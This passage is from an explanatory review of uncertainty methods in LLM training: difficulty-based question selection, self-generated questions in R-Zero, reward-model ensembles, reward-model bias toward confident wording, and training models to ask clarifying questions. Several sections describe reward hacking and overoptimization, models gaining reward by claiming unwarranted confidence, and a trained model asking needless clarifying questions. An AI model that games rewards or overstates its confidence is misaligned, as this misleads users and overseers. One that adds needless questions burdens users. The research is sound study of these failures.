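Thompson sampling matched DAPO with fewer than half the rollouts, but these counts exclude the first pass over all the questions. That pass took 303,760 rollouts, 19 times as many as one of these training runs. DAPO needed no first pass and used about 18,000 extra rollouts, so the prediction method would use less computation overall only if a developer reused the bins for at least 17 runs of this length.

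This was also one of the method's best settings. Across all ten settings, it beat random sampling by an average of 0.6 points, but it did worse than random sampling in three, all with only four questions per step. When Koyluoglu doubled the rank of the LoRA adapter, which gives the model more trainable weights, the advantage in the table shrank from 2.0 points to 0.5.

The results also weaken the usual explanation that such methods work by removing wasted groups. Across the ten settings, the share of wasted groups removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy. The variety of difficulty within each step predicted the gain much better (a correlation of 0.88), but deliberately increasing that variety helped much less than one would expect from the correlation.

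On other tasks, the method mostly saved computation. In programming, it reached random sampling's best accuracy with 63% of the training rollouts. On a financial research task with graded scores, only 1% of groups had identical rewards. There, the method came close to random sampling's final score with 45% of the rollouts but never exceeded that score. That comparison used a single run of each method.

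### How hard the questions should be

The variance formula favors questions with a 50% success rate, but slightly harder ones may be better in practice. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems and kept re-estimating the problems' difficulty. Staying with medium problems gave 64.5% accuracy. Moving to somewhat harder ones gave 65.9%, but moving further gave only 64.1%. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the differences are small.

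Very hard questions can also hurt training by taking up a large part of it. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), models trained on easy and medium questions did better than those trained on the full dataset.

Updating the selection of examples during training doesn't always work better than a fixed filter. *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a curriculum that replaces questions the model has mastered with harder ones. It outperformed random sampling with 87% fewer questions per pass, but it only matched two fixed filters that removed easier questions and used the full budget. With a larger pool of questions and a similar budget, it outperformed random sampling and both filters.

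The order of training questions may affect what a model retains more than what it can learn. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that training from easy to hard preserved more skill on hard problems, while training from hard to easy preserved skill on easy ones. Neither order widened the range of problems the models could solve. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a curriculum increased the number of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary RLVR.

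All these methods depend on noisy estimates of difficulty. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that repeated measurements agreed only 63% to 73% of the time when difficulty labels came from 8 to 16 rollouts. Reaching 90% agreement would take about 242 rollouts per question. Questions labelled unlearnable still improved during training, about a third as fast as the others, so removing them permanently loses some useful material. Large bins are less sensitive to this noise. In Koyluoglu's data, measuring with 16 rollouts instead of 8 moved 34% of the questions to another bin but hardly changed the bins' average reward variation.

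### Writing questions at the edge of ability

A model can also generate its own questions. In Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, two copies of one model take on different roles: one writes mathematics questions and the other, the solver, answers them. The solver attempts each question ten times. If a share p̂ of its answers match the most common one, the question writer earns

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

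minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the batch. A question with five matching answers earns 1, one with seven earns 0.6, and one with ten earns 0.

The two models train in turn. After its training, the question writer produces 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those with three to seven matching answers. The solver then trains on these questions, using the most common answer to each as the label, which is the majority-vote reward discussed earlier.

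After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests had risen from 42.6% to 49.9% (the paper also gives 49.1% for the trained model). The average was only 45.0% when the questions came from an untrained question writer, so rewarding uncertainty improved the questions. The method saves human work rather than computation, since filtering the questions takes 80,000 answers each round.

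The labels became less accurate as the questions became harder. Huang and colleagues measured this by comparing the labels for 200 questions from each round with GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct.

| Round | Accuracy of the first-round solver | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 79% |
| 2 | 53% | 69% |
| 3 | 47% | 63% |

In the third round, more than a third of the labels rewarded a wrong answer. Training for a fourth round lowered the model's average score from 49.1% to 46.5%. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, performed best after the first round.

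### Questions that stay uncertain for the wrong reason

A question can have a 50% success rate because it is ambiguous, rather than because it is at the edge of the model's ability. Suppose the question is how long it takes to get from Oslo to Bergen. The answer key gives the time by train, but half of the rollouts give the time by plane. The rewards vary as much as they can, but the model learns only which kind of trip the question's author meant.

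A wrong answer key is worse, because training then reinforces the error. Filtering by success rate removes such a question if the model never gives the key's wrong answer, since every reward is then 0. But if the model gives that answer half of the time, the question looks ideal because its measured success rate is 50%.

This problem grows with each round of R-Zero. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check 200 questions from each of five rounds for missing conditions, contradictions and ambiguity. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, the share was 27.6%.

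Huang and colleagues expected the filter to remove badly posed questions, because the solver's answers to these often agree very little. In later rounds, the filter probably raises their share instead, because valid questions drop out once the solver answers them consistently, while contradictory ones can keep getting mixed answers. The filter still helped overall in the first three rounds, since removing it lowered the mathematics average from 49.1% to 47.4%.

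To test whether invalid questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,273 questions, 507 of them (40%) invalid, then repeated the training with those 507 repaired. The final average score was 46.5% with the original questions and 49.9% with the repaired ones. The untrained model had scored 46.2%, so training on the original questions brought almost no lasting benefit. GPT-5.6-Sol made the repairs and may have improved the questions in other ways too.

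The questions also became repetitive. In a sample from the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the questions. R-Zero's penalty compares wording, so it treated many versions of the same problem as different.

Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, adds a separate signal for invalid questions. It first trains the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is flawed, using labels from GPT-5.6-Sol. If more than half of the solver's responses are "INVALID", the question writer loses reward. Otherwise, the question earns a reward for uncertainty unless it is a repeat. After ten rounds, the model trained with R-Quest scored 5.8 points above the untrained model, while the one trained with R-Zero scored 11.6 points below it.

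Another option is to reward the question writer for what the solver learns. He et al. mention one such method, CPMobius, which bases the reward on changes in the solver's performance. In principle, an ambiguous question would then earn little reward, even if the answers to it vary widely.

### Weighting tokens and ordering questions by entropy

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, although most tokens involve little choice. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. More than half had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% were above 0.67. The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", where the reasoning could go in different directions. The least uncertain ones mostly completed words or formulas.

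They then trained three models with DAPO, using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch to update the weights. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Updates from all tokens | Updates from the top 20% | Increase in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 37% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 24% |

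The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training on only the other 80% of tokens worked much worse than training on all of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that concentrating on uncertain tokens helps the model keep exploring different lines of reasoning. Some of the gain might also come from the longer answers, which take more computation to generate even though the method ignores most tokens in the update.

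Entropy here only determines which of a rollout's tokens the update applies to, unlike in the intrinsic rewards of the previous section. The true answers still determine whether training reinforces or discourages the rollout.

A developer can also use semantic entropy to order the training questions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a curriculum that goes from low to high semantic entropy. Measuring semantic entropy doesn't require an answer key, but it imperfectly predicts which questions GRPO can learn from. If a model's eight sampled answers to a question are all different and all wrong, semantic entropy is at its maximum of 3 bits, but every reward is 0, so there is no update.

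### What this means for calibration

The main experiments with DAPO, R-Zero, Thompson sampling and token selection measured accuracy, and in some cases efficiency, but not whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Koyluoglu reports a gain in "reliability", the share of problems that a model solves in all of 16 attempts. It averaged 15.1% with Thompson sampling and 14.2% with random sampling. The share solved at least once was nearly the same (75.0% and 75.5%), so the model mostly became more consistent on problems it could already solve. That helps users get right answers more often, but doesn't help them judge which answers to doubt.

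Choosing questions by success rate could interfere with calibration training. Suppose a model trained with RLCR gives three wrong answers to a question, with 90%, 50% and 10% confidence. Their rewards are −0.81, −0.25 and −0.01, so training on this group makes the model less confident on similar questions. DAPO's filter would discard the group because all the answers are wrong. A developer who wants both accuracy and calibration would therefore need to discard groups whose rewards are identical, rather than groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

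## Allowing for uncertainty in the reward model

When no program can check an answer, such as a letter of condolence, developers score it with a reward model. To train one, they show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training fits the scores to people's choices through the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

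If response A scores 1 point more than response B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%. An ordinary reward model doesn't indicate how uncertain a score is.

### How training finds the mistakes

An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces both kinds. Suppose the reward model badly overrates one answer in a thousand. A developer who samples four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 0.4% chance of drawing a badly overrated answer. With 12,500 samples, the developer is practically certain to draw one. Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, and it moves the language model towards answers unlike the ones people compared, which the reward model scores less accurately. Eventually the real quality falls while the scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

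One defense is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and to distrust answers on which they disagree. The score becomes

score = mean − k × spread

where the spread is usually the standard deviation of the models' scores, and k sets the degree of caution. Suppose three reward models score a safe answer 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and a doubtful one 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3.

| Rule | Safe answer | Doubtful answer |
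|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus standard deviation (k = 1) | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lowest score | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The doubtful answer has the higher mean reward, but it ranks lower once k is above about 0.27. If the penalty uses the variance, its weight has to be above 0.71 to reverse the ranking. Variance is in squared units, so a weight that works for one reward model may be too small or too large for another with a different scale.

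Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the variance penalty and the lowest score all approximate one formula:

score = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

E is the average over the possible scores. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. For the doubtful answer, β = 1 gives 0.73 and β = 0.1 gives 0.41.

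The reward models also need a common zero point. Adding 5 to the scores of both answers to a prompt doesn't change which answer the model predicts will be chosen, so two models can make the same predictions for every pair and still give very different scores. The usual remedy is to add a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### What ensembles fixed and what they missed

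In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the mean, the lowest score and the variance penalty on ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges, labelling the training pairs for these much smaller models and grading the final answers. In some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

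When the ensemble was used to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers, quality was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher with the noisy labels. Using the mean alone still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model (a weight of 0.01) prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered quality.

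Disagreement among the reward models suggests why caution helped. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had shifted the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a less favorable conclusion using real human preferences. The researchers pretrained five base models that differed only in their random seeds and made five reward models from each. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their rankings diverged as reinforcement learning changed the answers. The divergence was greater between reward models made from different base models.

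Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the pick with a summary from the starting model. The larger model scored the pick higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when an ensemble built on one base model did, and 90% when an ensemble built on five did. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as penalizing disagreement among its members, or better, so using more varied reward models helped more than the penalty.

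Even in the varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%, although people had not favored lists. In training for summary quality, summaries doubled in length. Penalizing disagreement can't prevent this, because the reward models' scores agree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a larger ensemble averages out independent errors but converges on any bias its members share.

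### Newer uncertainty estimates

An ensemble of full-sized reward models takes a lot of memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore estimates uncertainty from a single trained reward model. However, its method needs the reward model's training data, which developers often lack when they use someone else's reward model, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

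*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four designs that need less computation: several small output layers on one network, several LoRA adapters, random deactivation of parts of the network, and a final layer with a probability distribution over its weights. None was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of design. The two designs that keep the main network frozen worked much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model, but most earlier studies had started from general-purpose models. The comparison covers the uncertainty estimates, not language models trained with them.

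Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. They then use held-out data to set the width of the ranges so that at least 90% of the true scores fall inside. To use these ranges in GRPO, they multiply each answer's advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The noise variance comes from the width of the answer's range. The signal variance is the variance in the group's scores minus the average noise variance. The advantage halves if the two variances are equal, and shrinks to a tenth if the noise variance is nine times the signal variance.

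In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. The reward model gives a good short answer 8.0 and a long, repetitive one 20.0, and the four answers in the group average 9.0. Ordinary GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. The new weight would reduce the bad answer's advantage to almost nothing. But the good answer's advantage would still be negative, because the formula subtracts the unweighted average, which the bad answer has inflated.

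Pan and colleagues tested whether the ranges show which scores can be trusted. For each method, they kept the half of the test answers with the least uncertainty and measured R², the share of the variation in the true scores that the predictions explain.

| Test data | Random half | Best competing method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
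| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Using uncertainty to select answers helps a great deal, but only slightly more than the best competing method. The abstract also reports less reward hacking, but the experiments do not include reinforcement learning, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the 90% guarantee assumes answers like those in the held-out data, and reinforcement learning moves the model's answers away from those.

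*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that keeping a model close to its starting point during training on a fixed dataset can increase reward hacking in later reinforcement learning, when the model produces answers unlike those the reward models were trained on. Developers often assume that this caution makes the later training safer.

### Choosing which answers people compare

Uncertainty can also show a developer which pairs of answers people should compare to improve the reward model most. If the model is already nearly certain which answer people will prefer, asking them teaches little. Asking is more useful when several reward models disagree. If five models' estimates of the chance that people will prefer the first answer range from 10% to 90%, at least some of the models are wrong, and people's choices can help show which. If all five predict 50%, the two answers may be equally good,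 and asking may teach little.

According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original version of RLHF already asked people about the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) later found that using uncertainty to choose pairs achieved high performance with far fewer comparisons, but that the results depended heavily on the rule for choosing pairs.

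The largest reported reduction in comparisons comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on fewer than 20,000 comparisons, and it matched a model trained conventionally on 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, they expect the gap to widen, so that a million comparisons would achieve what a billion would with conventional training.

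Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. In the conventional method, people compared only answers from the original model. The new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, so people always compared answers from the current model. It also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing later in training.

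The human raters were also simulated. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices and evaluated the final models. Real raters disagree with one another and change their minds, so the saving with human judgments could be smaller.

In practice, a stronger model can also take over some of the labelling. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a method that sends only the most uncertain pairs to a large language model and uses its judgments directly in the training update. The reward model, which takes less compute to run, handles the rest.

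The penalty steers training away from answers whose reward is uncertain, but some of those answers may be excellent. A developer who only penalizes them will never find out which ones are, so it makes sense to also collect human judgments on them.

### Confident wording

A reward model can also distort the uncertainty a language model expresses. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of identical answers and added a confidence score between 7 and 10 to one copy and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even when people had rejected the answer. A language model trained on these rewards can get a higher reward by claiming high confidence in everything.

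Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. Both use PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO is based on. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on pairs of answers in which people clearly preferred one, with a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each answer. The reward model learns to give the higher score to the high-confidence copy of the preferred answer and to the low-confidence copy of the rejected one.

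The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. A program removes the stated confidence s (from 0 to 1) before the reward model scores the answer, then adjusts the score r̂:

reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − average)(s − 0.5)

The average is a running average of recent scores. If it is 1.0, the rewards are as follows.

| Score without confidence | States 90% | States 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
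| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Higher confidence now raises the reward only for answers that score above average. The reward is linear in s, so a model does best by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average score and 0% otherwise. Unlike under the Brier score, it has no incentive to state 70%. The factor of 2 is also the largest safe value, because with a larger one, a model stating zero confidence would get a higher reward for worse answers. Unsafe calibration rewards allow the same kind of reward gaming.

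The next table shows the average results for Llama-3-8B over six tests, including tests of science, everyday reasoning and school mathematics. The model answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 51.5% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| PPO | 54.1% | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| PPO, with requests for confidence | 53.8% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
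| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Ordinary PPO did little harm to calibration in this comparison. PPO did more damage when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included a request for a confidence score and the biased reward model graded the responses, which brought AUROC close to chance. Both corrections reversed this damage and lowered ECE further, with little effect on accuracy. But their AUROC was no better than before reinforcement learning, so the models became less overconfident without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, hardly changed (8.00 out of 10 for PPO, 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C).

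Both methods rely on human preference as a stand-in for correctness. If people prefer a fluent wrong answer, either method would teach the model to be confident in it.

The bias persists despite this work. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. Ideally, a hedge would slightly lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. Instead, all five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

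*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that reward models score plain statements higher than emphatic ones and give hedged statements negative scores.

Fein and colleagues' correction needs no retraining. They average the reward model's activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, take the difference as a direction, and remove that direction from the activations before the model computes a score. Hedged answers then scored higher in general. The model still scored plain answers higher where it had ranked the answers correctly without hedges, but it scored hedged ones higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The same technique reduced biases related to length and answer position, but not the tendency to reward agreement with the user.

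*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training towards those that remain, which can make them worse. For example, models tend to write longer answers when they hedge, so a developer who corrects the bias against hedging should also check whether the reward model favors length.

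## Training a model to ask the user when a request is unclear

When a model abstains because a request is unclear, the user has to work out what was missing. A question can get that information directly. Asking mainly helps when the model is uncertain about what the user wants, and rarely when it lacks a fact. For example, if a user writes "Book me a trip from Oslo to Bergen tomorrow morning", an assistant with every timetable may still be unable to tell whether to book a train or a flight. Both kinds of uncertainty can make the model's sampled answers disagree, so disagreement alone doesn't show whether a question would help.

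### What a question is worth

Suppose a correct booking is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The assistant assigns a 60% probability to the user wanting the train and 40% to the plane. If the user specifies which, it books correctly 95% of the time. If it guesses the train, its chance of success is 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. If it asks first, its chance is 0.95. Asking adds 0.38 to the expected value, so it is worthwhile if the burden on the user, in time and annoyance, is less than 0.38.

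More generally, asking adds

s × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the likeliest reading and s is the chance of success once the reading is known. This assumes that the reply settles the matter and that s is the same for every reading. The value falls to 0.05 if the assistant is already 95% sure of the reading. It also falls, to 0.08, if the readings stay at 60% and 40% but the assistant succeeds only 20% of the time.

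Wrong bookings usually do harm, which changes the comparison. The last column shows how much asking improves on the better alternative, whether that is guessing or doing nothing.

| Penalty for a wrong booking | Guess the train | Do nothing | Ask first | Asking adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 9 | −3.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula. If h is the conversation so far, a the question, o the user's reply and U(y) the value of outcome y to the user, the value of asking is

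V(a | h) = E[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

The value of asking the user a question is the expected value of the best action after the reply, averaged over possible replies, minus the expected value of the best action without asking. The net value also subtracts a penalty for asking.

Sometimes an assistant can answer both readings of a request instead of asking which one the user meant. If a user asks how long a trip takes, for example, it can give the times by train and by plane.

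When the assistant lacks a fact, it should usually look it up rather than ask. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test that divides a research question into steps at which the agent can search, ask or answer. Searching is enough when a step is clear, but at an ambiguous step it returns several candidates or no valid result, and the agent should ask the user for a clue before searching again. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) also considers the person's limited attention. Searching leaves them free to help with other tasks, but each failed search lowers the chance that the next one will succeed. Asking early can also be more attractive when the agent has other work to do while it waits for a reply.

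### Good and poor questions

Expected information gain measures how much a question should reduce doubt about the user's goal:

gain = H(goal) − Σ P(reply) × H(goal given that reply)

H is entropy, measured here in bits. It is 0.97 bits when the two probabilities are 60% and 40%. The user's answer to "Would you like the train or the plane?" reduces it to zero, so the gain is 0.97 bits.

"Will you have a suitcase?" is a poor question. Suppose half of the people who want the train would say yes, as would three quarters of those who want the plane. A yes, which has a probability of 60%, makes the two readings equally likely and raises the entropy to 1 bit. A no makes the train 75% likely and lowers the entropy to 0.81 bits. The average entropy after an answer is 0.92 bits, so the question reduces it by only 0.05 bits on average.

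A question can have a positive information gain and no value. After either reply to the suitcase question, the train is at least as likely as the plane, so the assistant might as well book the train, as it would have done without asking. Information gain also doesn't measure how much each detail matters. In an example from Pranav M R and colleagues, a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalog, the table probably matters more.

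### Rewards from simulated conversations

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that ordinary preference training discourages models from asking questions. People comparing two replies may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much over a clarifying question, because the question's benefit comes only later.

Their method scores a model's responses by simulating the turns that would follow. For each search query to which different people expected different answers, the model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. A simulated user for each expected answer replies to each question, and the model then answers. The score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. If three users expected three different answers, a direct answer can satisfy only one of them, while a good question may let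 the model satisfy all three. The model then trains on pairs of better and worse responses through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more probable. A direct answer wins any tie, but asking carries no other penalty, so a question that helps even slightly beats a direct answer.

The method improved the content of the questions more than the decision to ask them. Among versions of Llama 2 that always asked, the one trained on simulated outcomes scored 32.8 on F1, which measures the overlap between the answers given and those expected, while one trained with an ordinary reward model scored 28.3. A version that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices agreed with human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1%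 for random choices.

Uncertainty affects some of the supervised training before DPO, but not the scoring. For half of the supervised examples, Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from Llama 2 and had GPT-4 write a question that would distinguish between them. The other half used answers from human annotators. When Llama 2 was the model being trained, the final F1 was 28.3 with only the sampled answers, 25.9 with only the human answers, and 32.8 with both. The sampled answers helped the other two models less, perhaps because those models are uncertain about different things than Llama 2.

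Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the simulation to longer conversations and put a price on the user's time. The reward for a response is the average, over simulated continuations, of

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The token count covers what the user has to read or write, λ sets the penalty per token, and another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1. The formula doesn't include any measure of uncertainty. A question gets a higher reward than an answer only if the simulated conversations after it go better.

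After this training on programming conversations, Llama-3.1-8B also asked more questions on a separate test of conversational question answering. It asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous items, up from 16% before training, but also on about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The engagement score may contribute to these needless requests, since it can reward interaction for its own sake.

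*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh et al., 2025) uses GRPO to train a model on 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. One part of the reward is for writing the reasoning and a clarifying question in the required format. The other is a language model's rating of the question on qualities such as relevance and specificity. The model often discusses missing information in its reasoning, but the reward does not include a measure of the model's uncertainty. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B with simulated users.

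| Training | Tasks completed | Turns per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Supervised | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |

The conversations became shorter because the model asked for missing details early. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to DPO, which trained on pairs of conversations where one succeeded with a clarifying question and the other failed without one. The reward has no penalty for needless questions, and a response without a question gets at most partial credit for its format. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage repetitive questions in other settings. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the conversations, rated the questions and played the user, so the trained model may have learned partly what suits Claude Sonnet 4.

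### Disagreement among five models

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses uncertainty to decide both whether to ask and what to ask. Five different language models answer each request, and the uncertainty is the semantic entropy of their answers, not the uncertainty of the model in training. If four models agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50 (with natural logarithms). The threshold for asking is 0.45, so one differing answer is enough to trigger a question.

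A separate model reads the request and judges whether important information is missing. This judgment conflicted with the entropy rule on 52% of the training requests, and another model call decided those cases. Disagreement among answers is evidently only a rough guide to whether a request is unclear, perhaps because answers can also disagree when the model lacks knowledge.

To choose the question, a language model writes three candidate questions, each with a simulated reply, and the five models answer again after each exchange. Suppose their answers first split two, two and one, which gives an entropy of 1.05. If all five agree after one exchange, the entropy falls to zero, so the information gain is 1.05. If they split three to two after another, the gain is 0.38. The candidate with the highest gain becomes the training target. This only roughly estimates expected information gain, because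 it uses one simulated reply per question instead of averaging over the possible replies.

Llama-3.1-8B then learns from about 10,000 such examples through supervised training followed by GRPO. The GRPO reward depends on how well the response matches the prepared decision, on plausibility and on format. Entropy therefore influences training only through the prepared examples. Preparing each example takes up to 25 model calls, but the trained model needs no extra calls when it responds to users.

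The next table gives the share of correct decisions about whether to ask on three tests.

| Test | Requests that need a question | Before training | Supervised | With GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9% | 61.4% | 79.6% | 81.9% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 78.7% | 85.2% | 87.0% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 54.9% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

On IN3, a model that always asked would score 88%, slightly more than CLAIM does. The other two results are real improvements, though on CLAMBER the model still gets about a third of decisions wrong.

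A model trained on decisions from the entropy rule alone got 48.6% right on CLAMBER, no better than chance, and one trained on the separate judgments alone got 51.4%. Information gain affected what the model asked more than whether it asked. Without it, the share of the model's questions on ClariLM-test that were about the right missing detail fell from 55% to 43%, while the accuracy of the decision to ask fell by only 2 points.

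Yang and colleagues also tested whether one model's repeated answers could replace the five models. On IN3, repeated sampling flagged 34% of the requests as unclear, while the five models flagged 73%. A single model often interprets a request the same way every time, so its answers agree even when the user meant something else. On the other two tests, however, the five models flagged too many requests as unclear.

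### Information gain as the reward

Two other methods put the change in uncertainty into the reward itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a question by how much the simulated user's reply raises the log-probability that a model assigns to the user's true goal:

reward = log P(goal, with the reply) − log P(goal, without it)

In the booking example, a reply that settles the matter earns log₂(1/0.6) = 0.74 bits if the user wanted the train, and log₂(1/0.4) = 1.32 bits if the user wanted the plane. The expected information gain is the average of these, weighted by 60% and 40%, which is 0.97 bits. The average earned in practice equals this expected gain only if the assistant's probabilities are calibrated.

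*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a similar reward but measures the probability of the right answer with a frozen model, because scores from the model being trained would drift as it changed. The reward gives no signal in rollouts where the model asks nothing, so it can't teach a model that never asks to start asking, just as training can't reinforce abstention in a model that never abstains.

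### Recovering details the user left out

Pranav M R and colleagues test how much a model can find out by asking. They start from very detailed descriptions of photographs, hide 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrite the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks questions one at a time. A simulated user with the full description answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own description of the image, and a judge model checks which hidden details that description includes.

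The reward is the share of hidden details the assistant recovers, so 7 out of 10 earns 0.7. It measures the outcome that good questions should produce, which approximates the value of asking over the whole conversation, and it doesn't include the assistant's uncertainty. The researchers compare 32 rollouts of each request. Most rollouts include the details that are easy to guess, so those details hardly affect the relative scores, and training mainly reinforces questions that uncover details that are harder to guess.

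During training, the assistant asks one question per hidden detail. One version trains with patient users, who answer every question. Another trains with impatient users, who stop answering at a random point, on average after about two thirds of the questions. The table shows the share of hidden details recovered for 78 new images. Some figures are calculated from differences that the paper reports.

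| Questions | Simulated user | Before training | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15% | 14% | 18% |
| One per hidden detail | Patient | 28% | 78% | 76% |
| One per hidden detail | Impatient | 28% | 69% | 66% |
| Model decides when to stop | Patient | 12% | 70% | 63% |
| Model decides when to stop | Impatient | 13% | 62% | 58% |

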